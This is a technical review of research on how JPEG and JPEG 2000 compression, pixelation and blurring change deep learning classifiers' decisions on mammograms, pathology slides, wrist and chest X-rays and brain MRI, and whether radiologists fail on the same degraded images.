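In *Impact of image compression on deep learning-based mammogram classification*, Jo, Choi and colleagues (2021) ran what was then the most complete test in radiology. They applied JPEG 2000 compression at ten ratios to the mammograms of 9,111 women at South Korea's National Cancer Center, 1,753 of whom had cancer. The lowest three ratios, 15:1, 20:1 and 25:1, were the German, UK and Canadian limits for mammography, and the highest was 11,000:1. A small network with three convolutional layers then classified each mammogram as malignant or not. The table gives the network's AUROC.

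| Test images | Network trained on originals | Network trained at the same ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 25:1 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 1,000:1 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 5,000:1 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 10,000:1 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 11,000:1 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The AUROC of the network trained on original images held steady at compression ratios up to 1,000:1, 40 times the Canadian limit. At 10,000:1 it fell by 0.14. Training on images compressed at that ratio recovered 0.08, so distribution shift caused that part of the drop. Information loss probably caused the other 0.06, although a better network might have recovered some of it.

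These results support the defenders of compression less strongly than they appear to. At 5,000:1, a whole mammogram fits into a file of about 2 to 5 kB, which is too small to preserve specks of calcium a pixel or two wide. If the AUROC is still 0.87, the network's classifications can't have depended on those specks.

The likely reason is that Jo and colleagues compressed each image at full size and then shrank it to 30% before it reached the network. If that means 30% of each side, each pixel of the network's input covers about 11 original pixels, and averaging them would reduce a one-pixel speck from 64 grey levels above its background to about 6. JPEG 2000 also coarsens the finest level of detail first, and shrinking to 30% discards that level. Mild compression therefore removed mainly detail that the network would never have received.

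The network may have relied on larger features, such as masses. For one malignant case, Jo and colleagues mapped the areas that most influenced the decision. At compression ratios up to 5,000:1, these areas covered the lesion that a radiologist had marked. The network could also have used something unrelated to the lesion. About 43% of the women with cancer were under 50, compared with 24% of those without cancer, and younger women tend to have denser breasts. Overall density is still visible after extreme compression, so it could have helped to keep the AUROC stable.

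Other work suggests that shrinking images can itself reduce a classifier's accuracy. *Exploiting Patch Sizes and Resolutions for Multi-Scale Deep Learning* (2023) reports that when mammograms were coarsened from 0.1 to 0.2 mm per pixel, the classifier's AUROC fell by 0.028 on one dataset, CBIS-DDSM, and by 0.105 on another, GEHC. CBIS-DDSM consists of scanned films, which may contain less fine detail than their pixel count suggests. Jo and colleagues shrank their images to 30% of full size, so the pixels would have been about 0.23 to 0.33 mm wide, and their network may have lost a good deal of accuracy before the compression test began.

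Higher resolution also helps detectors find small masses. *Impact of Input Resolution in Mammographic Mass Detection* (2026) compares detectors, which draw a box around each mass, at several input sizes. Increasing the input from 512×416 to 1600×1280 pixels raised the median score for the smallest masses by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, considerably more than for larger ones. In one mammogram with two masses, one of nine models found both at the lowest resolution, and seven did at the highest. A detector that uses this detail could therefore lose more accuracy from compression than Jo and colleagues' network did.

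### Cancer cells in pathology slides

In *Impact of JPEG 2000 compression on deep convolutional neural networks*, Ghazvinian Zanjani, Zinger and colleagues (2019) used a 48-layer network to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. They took patches of 300×300 pixels from slides from two Dutch centres and compressed the patches themselves before giving them to the network. A patch counted as tumour if pathologists had marked more than 20% of its area.

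They scored the network with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of tumour patches found). If TP is the number of tumour patches found, FP the false alarms and FN the misses, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and a perfect score is 1. The table gives F1 for three ways of training.

| Test images | Trained on originals | Trained at the same ratio | Trained at 48:1 |
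|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.932 |
| 24:1 | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.939 |
| 48:1 | 0.883 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| 164:1 | 0.586 | 0.934 | 0.852 |

Ghazvinian Zanjani and colleagues are generous in concluding that the network trained on originals is robust up to 24:1. The formula implies that, for every 100 tumour patches the network found, it made about 9 errors on the originals and 16 at 24:1. The 95% confidence interval for its score on the originals doesn't overlap the interval at 8:1 or the one at 24:1.

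At 164:1 compression, retraining regained 94% of the lost F1, so nearly all the damage came from distribution shift. This is good evidence for the view that the model is at fault, at least for this task. But this task tolerates compression well, because a tumour cell is some 20 to 40 pixels wide at the study's magnification and a tumour patch contains many of them. The result may not carry over to a few isolated cancer cells, let alone to a speck of one or two pixels.

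### Fractures of a small wrist bone

Much milder compression can matter when the finding is a thin line. The scaphoid is a small bone in the wrist, and its fractures are easy to miss on X-rays. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* (Lin, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaphoid fracture classifier on 640 X-rays, 295 of which showed a fracture. Software cropped each image to the scaphoid, resized it to the network's input size of 240×240 pixels and then applied JPEG compression, so the resizing could not reduce the compression artifacts.

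The study used JPEG "compression strengths" from 10 to 90. If this scale is JPEG quality (Q) in reverse, the strongest setting is about Q 10. The counts below are calculated from the study's precision and recall.

| JPEG strength | Accuracy | Fractures missed (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| 10 | 91.4% | 34 | 21 |
| 30 | 89.2% | 46 | 23 |
| 50 | 86.9% | 54 | 30 |
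| 70 | 86.1% | 54 | 35 |
| 90 | 76.6% | 26 | 124 |

At compression strength 50, the classifier missed twice as many fractures as on the clean images, although its accuracy fell by only 5 points. At strength 90, the harshest setting, it missed 26 fractures, the same number as on the clean images, but false alarms rose fivefold. A hospital that checked only the share of fractures found would conclude that the harshest compression did no harm.

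Lin and colleagues call the network "surprisingly resilient" and write that its accuracy was above 81% at the strongest setting and 90% at strength 70. Their table lists 76.6% and 86.1% instead, and the precision and recall in it are consistent with these lower figures. Lin and colleagues also treat strength 70 as a 70% reduction in file size, but the two aren't equivalent.

They also took screenshots of the original scans in ordinary viewing software, as a doctor might before forwarding an image. Accuracy fell to between 78% and 86%, depending on the program and the size of the window.

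### Sending scans from remote clinics

In *Image Downsizing and Compression Impacts on AI-based Medical Image Classification*, Hung, da Silva and colleagues (2026) considered clinics that must send images over slow connections to a classifier elsewhere. One of their two models classified chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia or COVID-19, with 93.6% accuracy on 1,761 test images. When they compressed the full-size X-rays with JPEG at an average ratio of 28:1, the model began to mislabel images as COVID-19. The model did better with JPEG 2000, even at 46:1.

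Shrinking the X-rays to 256×256 pixels before compression worked even better, keeping accuracy close to the original level at 39:1 with JPEG and 46:1 with JPEG 2000. Hung and colleagues suggest that JPEG's blocks cause fewer breaks in the anatomy when each covers a larger area. A simpler explanation is that the network's input is 256×256 pixels, so most of the bits in a full-size file encode detail that never reaches the network. For an original of 1,024×1,024 pixels, shrinking alone reduces the data 16-fold. If the 39:1 includes that step, as it appears to, JPEG compressed the small image by only about 2.4:1.

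This makes sense for that model, but a radiologist might not be able to use the file the clinic sends. Shrinking gave no such advantage for the second model, which looked for tumours in brain MRI. Its accuracy was 95.5% on 179 test scans, and moderate compression did the model little harm.

Neena and Anil Kumar (2026), in *Optimizing Medical MRI Brain Image Classification through Compression Analysis*, also studied brain MRI. They resized 7,062 images in four classes (three types of tumour and no tumour) to 224×224 pixels, then applied JPEG 2000 at ratios up to 82:1. The PSNR of 43.5 dB at the mildest setting shows that the compression was lossy, although they call it lossless.

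They trained three networks separately at each compression ratio. ResNet50's accuracy was 96.8% on the originals, 98.7% at 4.33:1, 96.8% at 12.78:1 and 91.8% at 82:1. Mild compression is unlikely to have raised accuracy by nearly two percentage points, so much of that difference is probably chance variation between training runs, and the study can't detect smaller effects. On the 1,311 test images, ResNet50 made about 42 errors with the originals and 108 at 82:1. Because each network was trained on images with the same compression damage as its test images, the experiment doesn't show how accurate a hospital's existing classifier would be on compressed files.

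### Pixelation, enlarged hearts and small nodules

The best evidence on pixelation comes from studies of image resolution, because shrinking an image removes the same detail as pixelating it. Most of these studies train a separate network at each size. Each network can therefore adapt to its resolution, and the remaining drop in performance comes mainly from lost information.

*Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compared input sizes on 816,183 chest X-rays from seven datasets. The table gives the AUROC of the best network at each size, averaged over the datasets that include the finding.

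| Finding | 224×224 pixels | 512×512 pixels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.000 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.912 | 0.916 | +0.004 |
| Pneumonia | 0.825 | 0.837 | +0.012 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.892 | 0.915 | +0.023 |
| Small focal lesions, such as nodules | 0.786 | 0.821 | +0.035 |

This is the order the third view predicts. On a detector 43 cm wide, each pixel covers about 1.9 mm of the patient when the image is 224 pixels wide and 0.8 mm when it is 512. A 5 mm nodule is therefore less than 3 pixels wide in the smaller image and 6 in the larger, while a 15 cm heart is almost 80 pixels wide even in the smaller image. A collapsed lung falls in between because its sign is often a thin line at the lung's edge.

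Pixelation can still affect the detection of an enlarged heart, however. Sabottke and Spieler (2020), in *The Effect of Image Resolution on Deep Learning in Radiography*, trained networks on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays at sizes from 32×32 to 600×600 pixels. Enlarged hearts and nodules were among the findings that gained most when the size increased from 64 to 320 pixels. This fits the later results because the size of the detail that decides the diagnosis matters more than the size of the organ. Radiologists judge heart size by comparing the heart's width with the chest's, and the difference between normal and enlarged may be only a centimetre or two. That difference spans only 1.5 to 3 pixels in a 64-pixel image. In a 224-pixel image it spans 5 to 10, which is apparently enough.

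The resolution needed to detect a nodule is less settled. Sabottke and Spieler got their best results between 256 and 448 pixels. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found a significant gain from 512 to 1,024 pixels in only 2 of 15 comparisons, and some networks did much worse at 1,024. The smaller images were made from the larger ones, so the larger ones contain at least as much information, and those losses must come from difficulties in training. In *Optimal matrix size of chest radiographs for computer-aided detection* (2020), Kim, Lee and colleagues trained networks specifically to find nodules and masses and got the best results at 896 pixels.

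Even among nodules, the effect of shrinking an image depends on how obvious the nodule is. *Full-resolution Lung Nodule Segmentation from Chest X-ray Images using Residual Encoder-Decoder Networks* (2023) reports that low-resolution models were better at finding obvious nodules and that the full-resolution model was better at finding subtle ones. The paper suggests that shrinking smooths the image, which may make obvious nodules easier to locate but hides subtle ones. In an average over both kinds, the gain on obvious nodules would partly offset the loss on subtle ones, which are the nodules radiologists need help finding.

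A classifier can also have a good average score at very low resolution. Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) obtained a mean AUROC of 0.775 over 14 labels from 64×64-pixel images, in which a small nodule is less than a pixel wide (*Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance*).

A classifier's accuracy can depend on file format as well as image size. *Deep convolutional network-based chest radiographs screening model for pneumoconiosis* (2024) covers screening for a lung disease caused by dust, which often appears as many tiny spots. On 512×512-pixel images, accuracy was 95% for DICOM, the hospital format, and 89% for JPEG. On 256×256-pixel images, it was 90% for DICOM and 87% for JPEG. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rounding in JPEG compression, because converting a scan to an ordinary JPEG also merges grey levels.

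### Decisions that change while the average stays still

Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 images. After compression, 50 of its correct answers become wrong and 50 of its wrong answers become right. Accuracy is still 90%, but the decision has changed on 100 images, so the flip rate (the share of images on which the decision changes) is 10%.

In a task with two classes, let a be the number of answers that go from right to wrong, b the number that go from wrong to right, and N the number of images. Then

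change in accuracy = (b − a) / N

flip rate = (a + b) / N

Compression or pixelation can change many of a classifier's answers without changing its accuracy, because answers that change from wrong to right can offset those that change from right to wrong. With more than two classes, an answer can also change from one wrong diagnosis to another, which raises the flip rate but doesn't affect accuracy.

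New errors and corrections may have very different consequences. If the 50 new errors are missed cancers and the 50 corrections are false alarms avoided in healthy women, the classifier is much more dangerous even though its accuracy is the same.

In Lin and colleagues' results for the mildest JPEG setting, for example, accuracy fell by 0.6 points, or 4 images out of 640. But the classifier missed 8 more fractures and raised 4 fewer false alarms, so at least 12 decisions (2%) changed. As many as 106 (17%) could have changed, if the 26 fractures missed before compression and the 34 missed afterwards were in entirely different patients, and the same was true of the false alarms. Narrowing this range requires image-by-image results.

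Jo and colleagues' AUROC of 0.87 is even less informative about individual decisions, because it depends only on how the network ranks the images. It could be 0.87 whether many decisions changed among women with scores near the threshold or none did.

Flip rates isolate the effect of compression only if the same trained network classifies both versions of each image. Two networks trained separately on identical data will classify some patients differently because training is partly random. Comparing Neena and Anil Kumar's networks across compression ratios would therefore count some flips that compression didn't cause.

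### Why the answer changes

Loss of fine detail is the most direct cause of changed decisions. Lin and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with other damage. A moderate blur left their images with an SSIM of 0.954, and the classifier's accuracy was 80.8%. JPEG compression at strength 50 left a slightly lower SSIM of 0.941, but accuracy was higher, at 86.9%. Blur weakens all fine detail, whereas JPEG at that strength keeps the stronger edges, which probably include many fracture lines.

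A network may also respond to the seams between JPEG blocks as if they were anatomy. This would explain why Hung and colleagues' chest X-ray model did worse with JPEG at 28:1 than with JPEG 2000 at 46:1. Lin and colleagues' scaphoid model, however, produced false fractures even without JPEG blocks. When they shrank the whole X-ray to a width of 400 pixels and enlarged the scaphoid again, they got 155 false alarms, more than at the strongest JPEG setting. So seams may not be the reason for the false fractures under JPEG, even though seams and fractures are both thin lines. Perhaps the network had learned to associate crisp bone texture with a healthy scaphoid, so that it classified scaphoids with blurred texture as fractured.

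Whether a given amount of compression or pixelation changes a classifier's decision depends on how close the image's original score was to the threshold. If a classifier labels scores above 0.5 malignant and compression moves each score by at most 0.05, only images that originally scored between 0.45 and 0.55 can change label. Large, obvious tumours will keep their label, and the labels that change will be those of doubtful cases, for which a second opinion is most useful.

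If compression shifts most scores in the same direction, it changes the classifier's ranking of images less than its decisions. In the pathology study, AUROC at 32:1 fell only from 0.992 to 0.974, while F1 fell from 0.956 to 0.908. Choosing a new threshold for compressed images might recover part of such a loss in F1 without retraining.

Results also depend on whether the images were already compressed before the experiment. Ghazvinian Zanjani and colleagues' "uncompressed" slides were JPEG files at quality 80 with reduced colour detail, and Hung and colleagues' test images were also slightly compressed. Because the baseline images had already lost some detail, the measured drop understates the effect of compressing a raw scan. Training on compressed images may also have made the network less sensitive to mild JPEG damage, which would make it look more robust than one trained on raw scans.

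Compression in the training data can also mislead a classifier. Hung and colleagues trained their model largely on COVID-19 images from a collection that drew on public repositories, hospitals and physicians, while other X-rays came from a separate dataset. If the COVID-19 images had more compression damage, the network could have learned to associate blockiness with COVID-19. That would explain its bias under JPEG compression, but nobody appears to have tested this guess.

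### Training on compressed images

Training on compressed images works well against distribution shift, but a network trained only on images damaged by compression does worse on originals than one trained on originals. Ghazvinian Zanjani and colleagues' network trained at 48:1 made about 15 errors on the original slides for every 100 tumour patches it found, compared with 9 for the network trained on originals. Jo and colleagues' network trained at 10,000:1 reached an AUROC of 0.82 on original mammograms, compared with 0.87.

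Training on a mix of compression ratios is a better approach. When Jo and colleagues trained a network on images ranging from originals to those compressed at 11,000:1, it did better at the two highest ratios than a network trained on originals alone. A developer would need to include images from the encoders that hospitals use, because training on the blur of JPEG 2000 may not prepare a network for the blocks of JPEG.

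### An experiment that would settle it

These studies don't settle whether compression at 25:1 or below, the range that matters most, changes a classifier's decision. Jo and colleagues found no change at those ratios, but their network probably never received the smallest specks. Lin and colleagues found more missed fractures even at mild settings, but they used small crops, and their settings don't translate into a hospital's compression ratios.

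A decisive test would use a strong mammography classifier that works at full resolution and images of several hundred biopsy-proven cancers visible only as microcalcifications, plus images of large masses and healthy breasts. Researchers would compress every image in small steps from 5:1 to well beyond the published limits, run the same trained network on each version, and record every score. They would report how often decisions changed from positive to negative and from negative to positive, separately for microcalcifications and masses. They would then retrain the network on compressed images, several times at each compression level, to measure how much the results vary by chance.

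If almost no decisions about the specks changed at 25:1, the published limits would hold for that classifier. If many decisions changed and retraining reversed the changes, the original network caused the problem. If the retrained classifier still missed the cancers with specks but found the masses, the compression had probably removed the evidence needed to detect those cancers.

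## Whether experts and classifiers fail at the same point

Experiments on classifiers alone can show that a network misses more cancers in compressed images, but not whether a radiologist would miss the same ones. To find out, researchers have to show experts and classifiers the same damaged images. If the experts still find a cancer that the classifier misses, the image still contains the evidence and the classifier failed to use it. If both miss it, the image may have lost the evidence, though they could also have missed it for different reasons.

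The most careful comparison of this kind in medicine includes the hard case of calcium specks in mammograms, but it used smooth blurring instead of JPEG compression or pixelation.

### Ten radiologists and nine strengths of filtering

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) tested radiologists and neural networks on 720 screening mammography exams covering 1,440 breasts. Of those breasts, 62 had cancer, 356 had a benign finding, and the other 1,022 had no biopsy.

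They damaged the images with a Gaussian low-pass filter, which weakens fine ripples and leaves broad ones almost alone. It multiplies a ripple of frequency D by

exp(−D² / 2D₀²)

where D₀ sets the strength. They express the strength as a wavelength, 1/D₀, in millimetres on the breast. A ripple of exactly that wavelength keeps 61% of its height, and one half as long keeps 14%. One of the nine strengths was no filtering at all, and the other eight ran from 0.17 mm to 4 mm.

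The lone speck in the earlier worked example is one pixel, 64 grey levels brighter than its background. With pixels of 0.07 mm, the mildest filter would reduce that difference to 41 levels. Filtering at a wavelength of 0.4 mm would reduce it to 12 levels, and at 4 mm to about a tenth of a level. A mass 10 mm across would keep its brightness in the middle even at 4 mm, and only its border would blur.

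Ten radiologists read all 720 exams. For each reader and exam, software picked one of the nine strengths at random and applied it to every view, and the radiologist then said whether each breast contained a cancer. No radiologist saw the same exam twice, so none could recognise a lesion from having seen a clearer copy. The drawback is that each radiologist judged each breast at only one of the nine strengths.

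Five networks, trained from different random starting points, each classified every exam at all nine strengths, since they couldn't remember exams they had already seen. The main design, GMIC, zooms in on suspicious areas. A second design, DMV, examines several views together without zooming in, and it led to the same conclusions.

### The model behind the results

Some radiologists are more cautious than others, and by chance some will get harder exams at the stronger settings. To separate these effects from the effect of filtering, Makino and colleagues fitted a Bernoulli model, which treats each answer as a yes-or-no draw with its own probability. The probability that reader r calls breast n malignant at filter strength s is

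P(yes) = logistic(b_g + μₙ + γ_{s,g} + ν_{r,g})

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability and g is the type of lesion. The term b_g is the general tendency to call that type malignant. The term μₙ is how suspicious this particular breast looks, whoever reads it and however blurred it is. The term ν_{r,g} is the reader's personal leaning for that type of lesion, which is high for a radiologist who recalls many patients. That leaves γ_{s,g}, the effect of filtering at strength s on lesions of type g. If the four terms add up to 1 without filtering, the probability of a yes is 73%. A filter that lowers γ by 2 reduces it to 27%.

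They call γ the effect on predictive confidence, meaning how readily a reader says "malignant", whether or not that is right. To measure correctness, they drew simulated answers from the fitted model and calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of answers for malignant and non-malignant breasts. For yes-or-no answers, this is the share of cancers called malignant minus the share of other breasts called malignant. A reader who calls 70% of cancers and 10% of other breasts malignant scores 0.60.

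The model can't represent one important kind of damage. For two breasts n and m with the same type of lesion, the same reader and the same filter, every term except μ cancels:

log-odds(n) − log-odds(m) = μₙ − μₘ

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the filter. Benign and malignant calcifications appear to share a type in the model, so under the model, filtering never brings them closer together on this scale. The model can represent blurred specks looking less suspicious and more like ordinary tissue, but not a fine line of calcium coming to look like a harmless clump, which is the loss that matters most for deciding on a biopsy. About four-fifths of the lesions of each type were benign, so the estimates of γ depend mostly on benign lesions. Makino and colleagues have published the predictions, so other researchers could fit a model with separate terms for benign and malignant lesions.

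### Calcium specks and soft-tissue lesions

Makino and colleagues analysed microcalcifications separately from soft-tissue lesions, which included masses, asymmetries (areas denser than in the other breast) and architectural distortions (tissue pulled out of its normal pattern). They merged these three types partly because the exams contained only 30 such cancers.

For microcalcifications, filtering reduced the confidence of both radiologists and networks and made both worse at separating breasts with cancer from other breasts. The radiologists' ability to separate them fell steadily over the weaker filters and then levelled off, while the networks' ability held steady over the weaker filters and fell under the stronger ones.

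For soft-tissue lesions, filtering had almost no effect on the radiologists, but it made the networks' predictions less confident and worse at separating cancers from non-cancers. The radiologists could still distinguish the two, so the filtered images contained the necessary evidence, but the networks did not use it.

Makino and colleagues changed their interpretation of the microcalcification result between versions of their paper. In the 2020 preprint, which has the same title as the journal version, they concluded from the different shapes of the curves that networks and radiologists rely on different fine detail. In the journal version, they say only that both are sensitive to filtering, and that the study can't establish whether the two use different features.

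The later caution is justified because the study included few cancers. Ten radiologists produced about 260 readings of its 26 malignant microcalcifications, or about 29 at each strength. A detection rate based on 29 readings has a 95% margin of error of up to 18 percentage points, and the margin for soft-tissue cancers is about 17 points. The study can therefore rule out a collapse in the radiologists' performance on soft-tissue lesions, but not a moderate decline at any one strength.

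When the two types of lesion were pooled, radiologists and networks appeared about equally sensitive to filtering. An invented example with equal numbers of each type of cancer shows how this can happen.

| Cancers found | Calcium specks | Soft-tissue lesions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, radiologists and network | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Filtered, radiologists | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Filtered, network | 60% | 60% | 60% |

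The images still contain the evidence for the soft-tissue lesions that the network newly misses. The last column alone would suggest that this evidence was lost, because it pools the two types of cancer and shows radiologists and the network failing together. The pooled figure would also change with the mix of cancers, even if performance on each type stayed the same.

Separating lesions by type leaves fewer cases in each group. Makino and colleagues recommend separating them only where radiologists diagnose them in different ways. For compression, grouping lesions by the size of the detail that decides the diagnosis is probably most useful.

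### What retraining can separate

The retraining test estimates how much of a network's loss comes from distribution shift and how much from information loss. Let A be a network's score on the originals, B its score on corrupted images, and C the score on the same corrupted images of a network trained on that corruption. The total loss then has two parts:

A − B = (C − B) + (A − C)

Retraining recovers the first part, C − B, which measures distribution shift. The second part, A − C, remains after retraining and estimates information loss. Jo and colleagues' figures of 0.08 and 0.06 for mammograms compressed at 10,000:1 come from this subtraction.

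For soft-tissue lesions, Makino and colleagues found that networks trained on filtered images distinguished breasts with cancer from those without about as well as networks trained and tested on the originals. Nearly all of the drop in performance therefore came from distribution shift, which agrees with the radiologists' results. For microcalcifications, retraining helped only slightly and performance remained worse, particularly under the strongest filters, which suggests information loss.

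The unrecovered part, A − C, can overestimate the loss if a network trains poorly on blurred images that still contain enough evidence. A retrained network may also switch from the specks to something else that accompanies cancer, such as a nearby mass, in which case A − C underestimates the loss. The test is more convincing when an expert's results support the same conclusion, as they did for both types of lesion.

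Unlike the networks, radiologists can't practically retrain on thousands of blurred mammograms. Makino and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much filtering affected radiologists by removing detail and how much by making the images look unfamiliar. They also noticed that on microcalcifications, the retrained networks' performance dropped less from its level on clean images than the radiologists' did. If so, some evidence survived filtering that the radiologists weren't using, and judging by their failure alone would overstate how much was lost.

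In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) distinguish mechanisms that are necessary for a visual task from mechanisms that are only sufficient. The fine detail the networks used in soft-tissue lesions was sufficient but not necessary, since retrained networks could do the task without it. If a network's score drops after filtering, the network was using the lost detail, but the diagnosis may not require that detail.

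*Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020) found that further training on JPEG images also effectively reduces the loss of performance on everyday photographs. It recommends this where labelled data are plentiful and results on uncompressed images don't matter. One would expect retraining to work for objects that fill much of the picture, but this result doesn't show that it would work for specks of calcium.

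### Detail outside the suspicious area

Makino and colleagues then tested where in the image the networks found the fine detail they used. Seven radiologists read 120 of the exams unfiltered and drew up to three boxes per view around the areas that looked most suspicious. The researchers filtered only the inside of the boxes, only the outside, or the whole image, then ran the networks trained on the original images on these filtered versions.

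For microcalcifications, mild filtering inside the boxes did about as much harm as filtering the whole image, so the networks were mainly using the same places as the radiologists. Under strong filters, the harm from filtering inside the boxes stopped growing, while the harm from filtering outside them kept growing. For soft-tissue lesions, filtering outside the boxes had a similar effect to filtering the whole image, so most of the fine detail that the networks used was evidently in parts of the breast that the radiologists didn't find suspicious.

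This result fits poorly with the preprint's suggestion that networks rely on the borders of soft-tissue lesions while radiologists use the bright interior. A box around a lesion would normally contain most of its border, so under that explanation filtering inside the box should have done more harm. The journal version instead mentions networks' known tendency to rely on texture more than shape.

JPEG compression can leave the lesion in a mammogram intact while removing faint texture throughout the breast. A network that relies on that texture may then classify the image differently, even though no radiologist would.

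### From smooth filtering to JPEG and pixelation

The result for microcalcifications should carry over to pixelation. Filtering and pixelation both average neighbouring pixels, so they can be compared by how far they spread a single point. A filter of wavelength λ spreads it about as much as pixelation with squares 0.55λ wide. The eight filters therefore correspond roughly to squares 0.09 mm to 2.2 mm wide, or about 1 to 31 pixels of a full-size mammogram. ImageNet-C's strongest pixelation has squares four pixels wide, which corresponds to a filter of about 0.5 mm, towards the weaker end of the range, where the radiologists were already losing separation. Pixelation is also harder to undo than smooth blur, so it should destroy at least as much evidence about small specks.

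JPEG is less similar to a smooth filter. The filter weakens bright and faint specks in the same proportion, but JPEG's effect on a speck depends on its contrast and its position in the block grid. We therefore can't use the filtering study to predict the Q at which radiologists would begin to miss cancers.

The radiologists' resilience on soft-tissue lesions is even less certain to carry over to JPEG compression and pixelation. Makino and colleagues deliberately chose a filter that leaves no visible artefacts. JPEG seams and the hard edges of pixelation could distract a radiologist from a mass even when the image still contains evidence of it. They could also disturb a network more than smooth blur does, which would make retraining more important.

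### Pathologists' limits and the networks' curves

*Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning* (2020), a comparison in pathology, did use JPEG and JPEG 2000. Chen, Janowczyk and Madabhushi trained a version of AlexNet for each of three tasks on tissue slides: outlining cell nuclei, outlining breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, and finding lymphocytes, a type of immune cell. They compressed the test images in steps and asked pathologists for the strongest compression at which they would still feel comfortable doing the same task.

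The table compares the pathologists' limits with the networks' JPEG 2000 results. These results are F1 scores for nuclei and lymphocytes and AUROC for cancer, calculated pixel by pixel.

| Task | Network on originals | Before the steep fall | At the strongest compression | Pathologist's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclei | 0.83 | 0.80 at about 33:1 | 0.3 | 30 dB, about 33:1 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | 0.81 | 0.79 at 25:1 | 0.4 | 22 dB, about 100:1 |
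| Lymphocytes | 0.90 | 0.89 at 20:1 | 0.2 | 30 dB, about 14:1 |

Chen and colleagues describe the limits of pathologists and networks as similar, which is fair for nuclei. For lymphocytes, the pathologist's limit came at slightly lighter compression than the network's. For cancer in lymph nodes, the pathologist accepted files a quarter of the size at which the network's score began to fall steeply. In one example from this task, the network's outline changed drastically below 35 dB, while the pathologist accepted the image down to 22 dB, where the mean squared error is 20 times as large as at 35 dB.

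The network's lowest AUROC on that task, 0.4, also suggests that the problem was in the model. If compression had only removed the evidence, the AUROC should have fallen to about 0.5. Instead, the network ranked healthy tissue above cancer more often than not, so something in the compressed images shifted its scores in the wrong direction.

Training on images compressed at a range of strengths helped most at intermediate strengths. It raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.093 between 21 and 27 dB, but by only 0.005 to 0.039 between 18 and 20 dB. Between 30 and 40 dB, where there was little lost F1 to recover, the gain was only 0.01. This is the pattern to expect if distribution shift causes much of the lost F1 at intermediate strengths and information loss becomes the main cause at the extreme. However, a small network trained on many strengths at once might also do poorly on the most heavily compressed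 images.

The evidence from pathologists is weak. Each task had only one pathologist, so the study can't show how much pathologists differ, though Chen and colleagues suggest that their judgements vary little. The pathologists looked at ten images per level and reported how comfortable they felt, but nobody measured whether they outlined nuclei or cancer correctly. Their comfort could therefore overstate or understate their accuracy. The slides for nuclei and lymphocytes were also already JPEG files at quality 70 before the experiment.

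In *The Effect of Lossy Compression on 3D Medical Images Segmentation* (2024), two radiologists could not tell scans compressed with JPEG 2000 from the originals at ratios up to 5:1, but almost always could at 50:1. Like Flint's paired test, this one measured whether compression was visible, not whether it changed the diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues also describe a 2010 experiment by Doyle, Monaco and Madabhushi on prostate slides. The compression limit based on the pathologist's reading was about 67:1, but an older type of program kept its accuracy to within 3% at about 250:1. It classified tissue by large structures, such as the size and position of the openings in glands, and these survive heavy compression. A program can therefore tolerate more compression than an expert, without detecting anything the expert can't, if it relies on coarser features that happen to be enough for the test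 set.

### Whether both fail on the same images

Experts and a classifier may begin to fail at the same compression ratio but on different patients' images. Suppose that at Q 10 radiologists miss 30 of 100 cancers and a network also misses 30. If their errors were unrelated, they would have about 9 misses in common. If they have 25 in common, a shared cause is much more likely, and the damage to the image is an obvious candidate.

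Experts and classifiers will fail on some of the same images even before any compression, because certain images are difficult for everyone. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) compared dermatologists' diagnoses on two sets of skin images with no added corruption, one that every network in the study had classified correctly and one that every network had misclassified. The dermatologists were reliable on the first set but did far worse on the second, where they identified none of the cases of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.

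On the easy images, they mainly confused diagnoses that look alike, such as moles and melanomas, while on the hard ones they often chose a diagnosis that normally looks quite different from the labelled one. Most of them diagnosed some images labelled melanoma as actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage. These images may lack the evidence for their labels, but some of the labels could simply be wrong. A study comparing experts and classifiers on compressed images therefore has to subtract the overlap in their errors on the originals, and it needs labels confirmed by biopsy.

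### Vision-language models and radiologists on the same X-rays

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a current comparison of vision-language models with clinicians on the same damaged images. The researchers blacked out parts of chest X-rays instead of compressing them, which removes evidence from a known place. The systems they tested included five vision-language models whose trained parameters are public and two language models that received no image.

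On 200 intact X-rays, half of which showed the finding in question, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored 50% to 73%. The researchers then placed a black rectangle over the area that another radiologist had marked as showing the finding. One of the two radiologists changed 38% of previously correct answers and the other changed 13%. The three vision-language models that made real use of the images changed 21% to 28%. When a rectangle of equal area covered a far corner instead, the radiologists changed 5% or fewer of their answers and the models about 5%, so the models were not merely reacting to the rectangle.

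The models' results fall between those of the two radiologists, but the radiologists differ almost threefold, so this is little evidence that experts and models fail at the same point. Part of the difference may come from the marked areas, since one radiologist judged that only half of them covered the main location of the finding. In that half, the radiologists changed 62% and 24% of their correct answers, and the models changed 19% to 36%. A study with one reader could therefore place the point at which experts fail almost anywhere within the radiologists' range.

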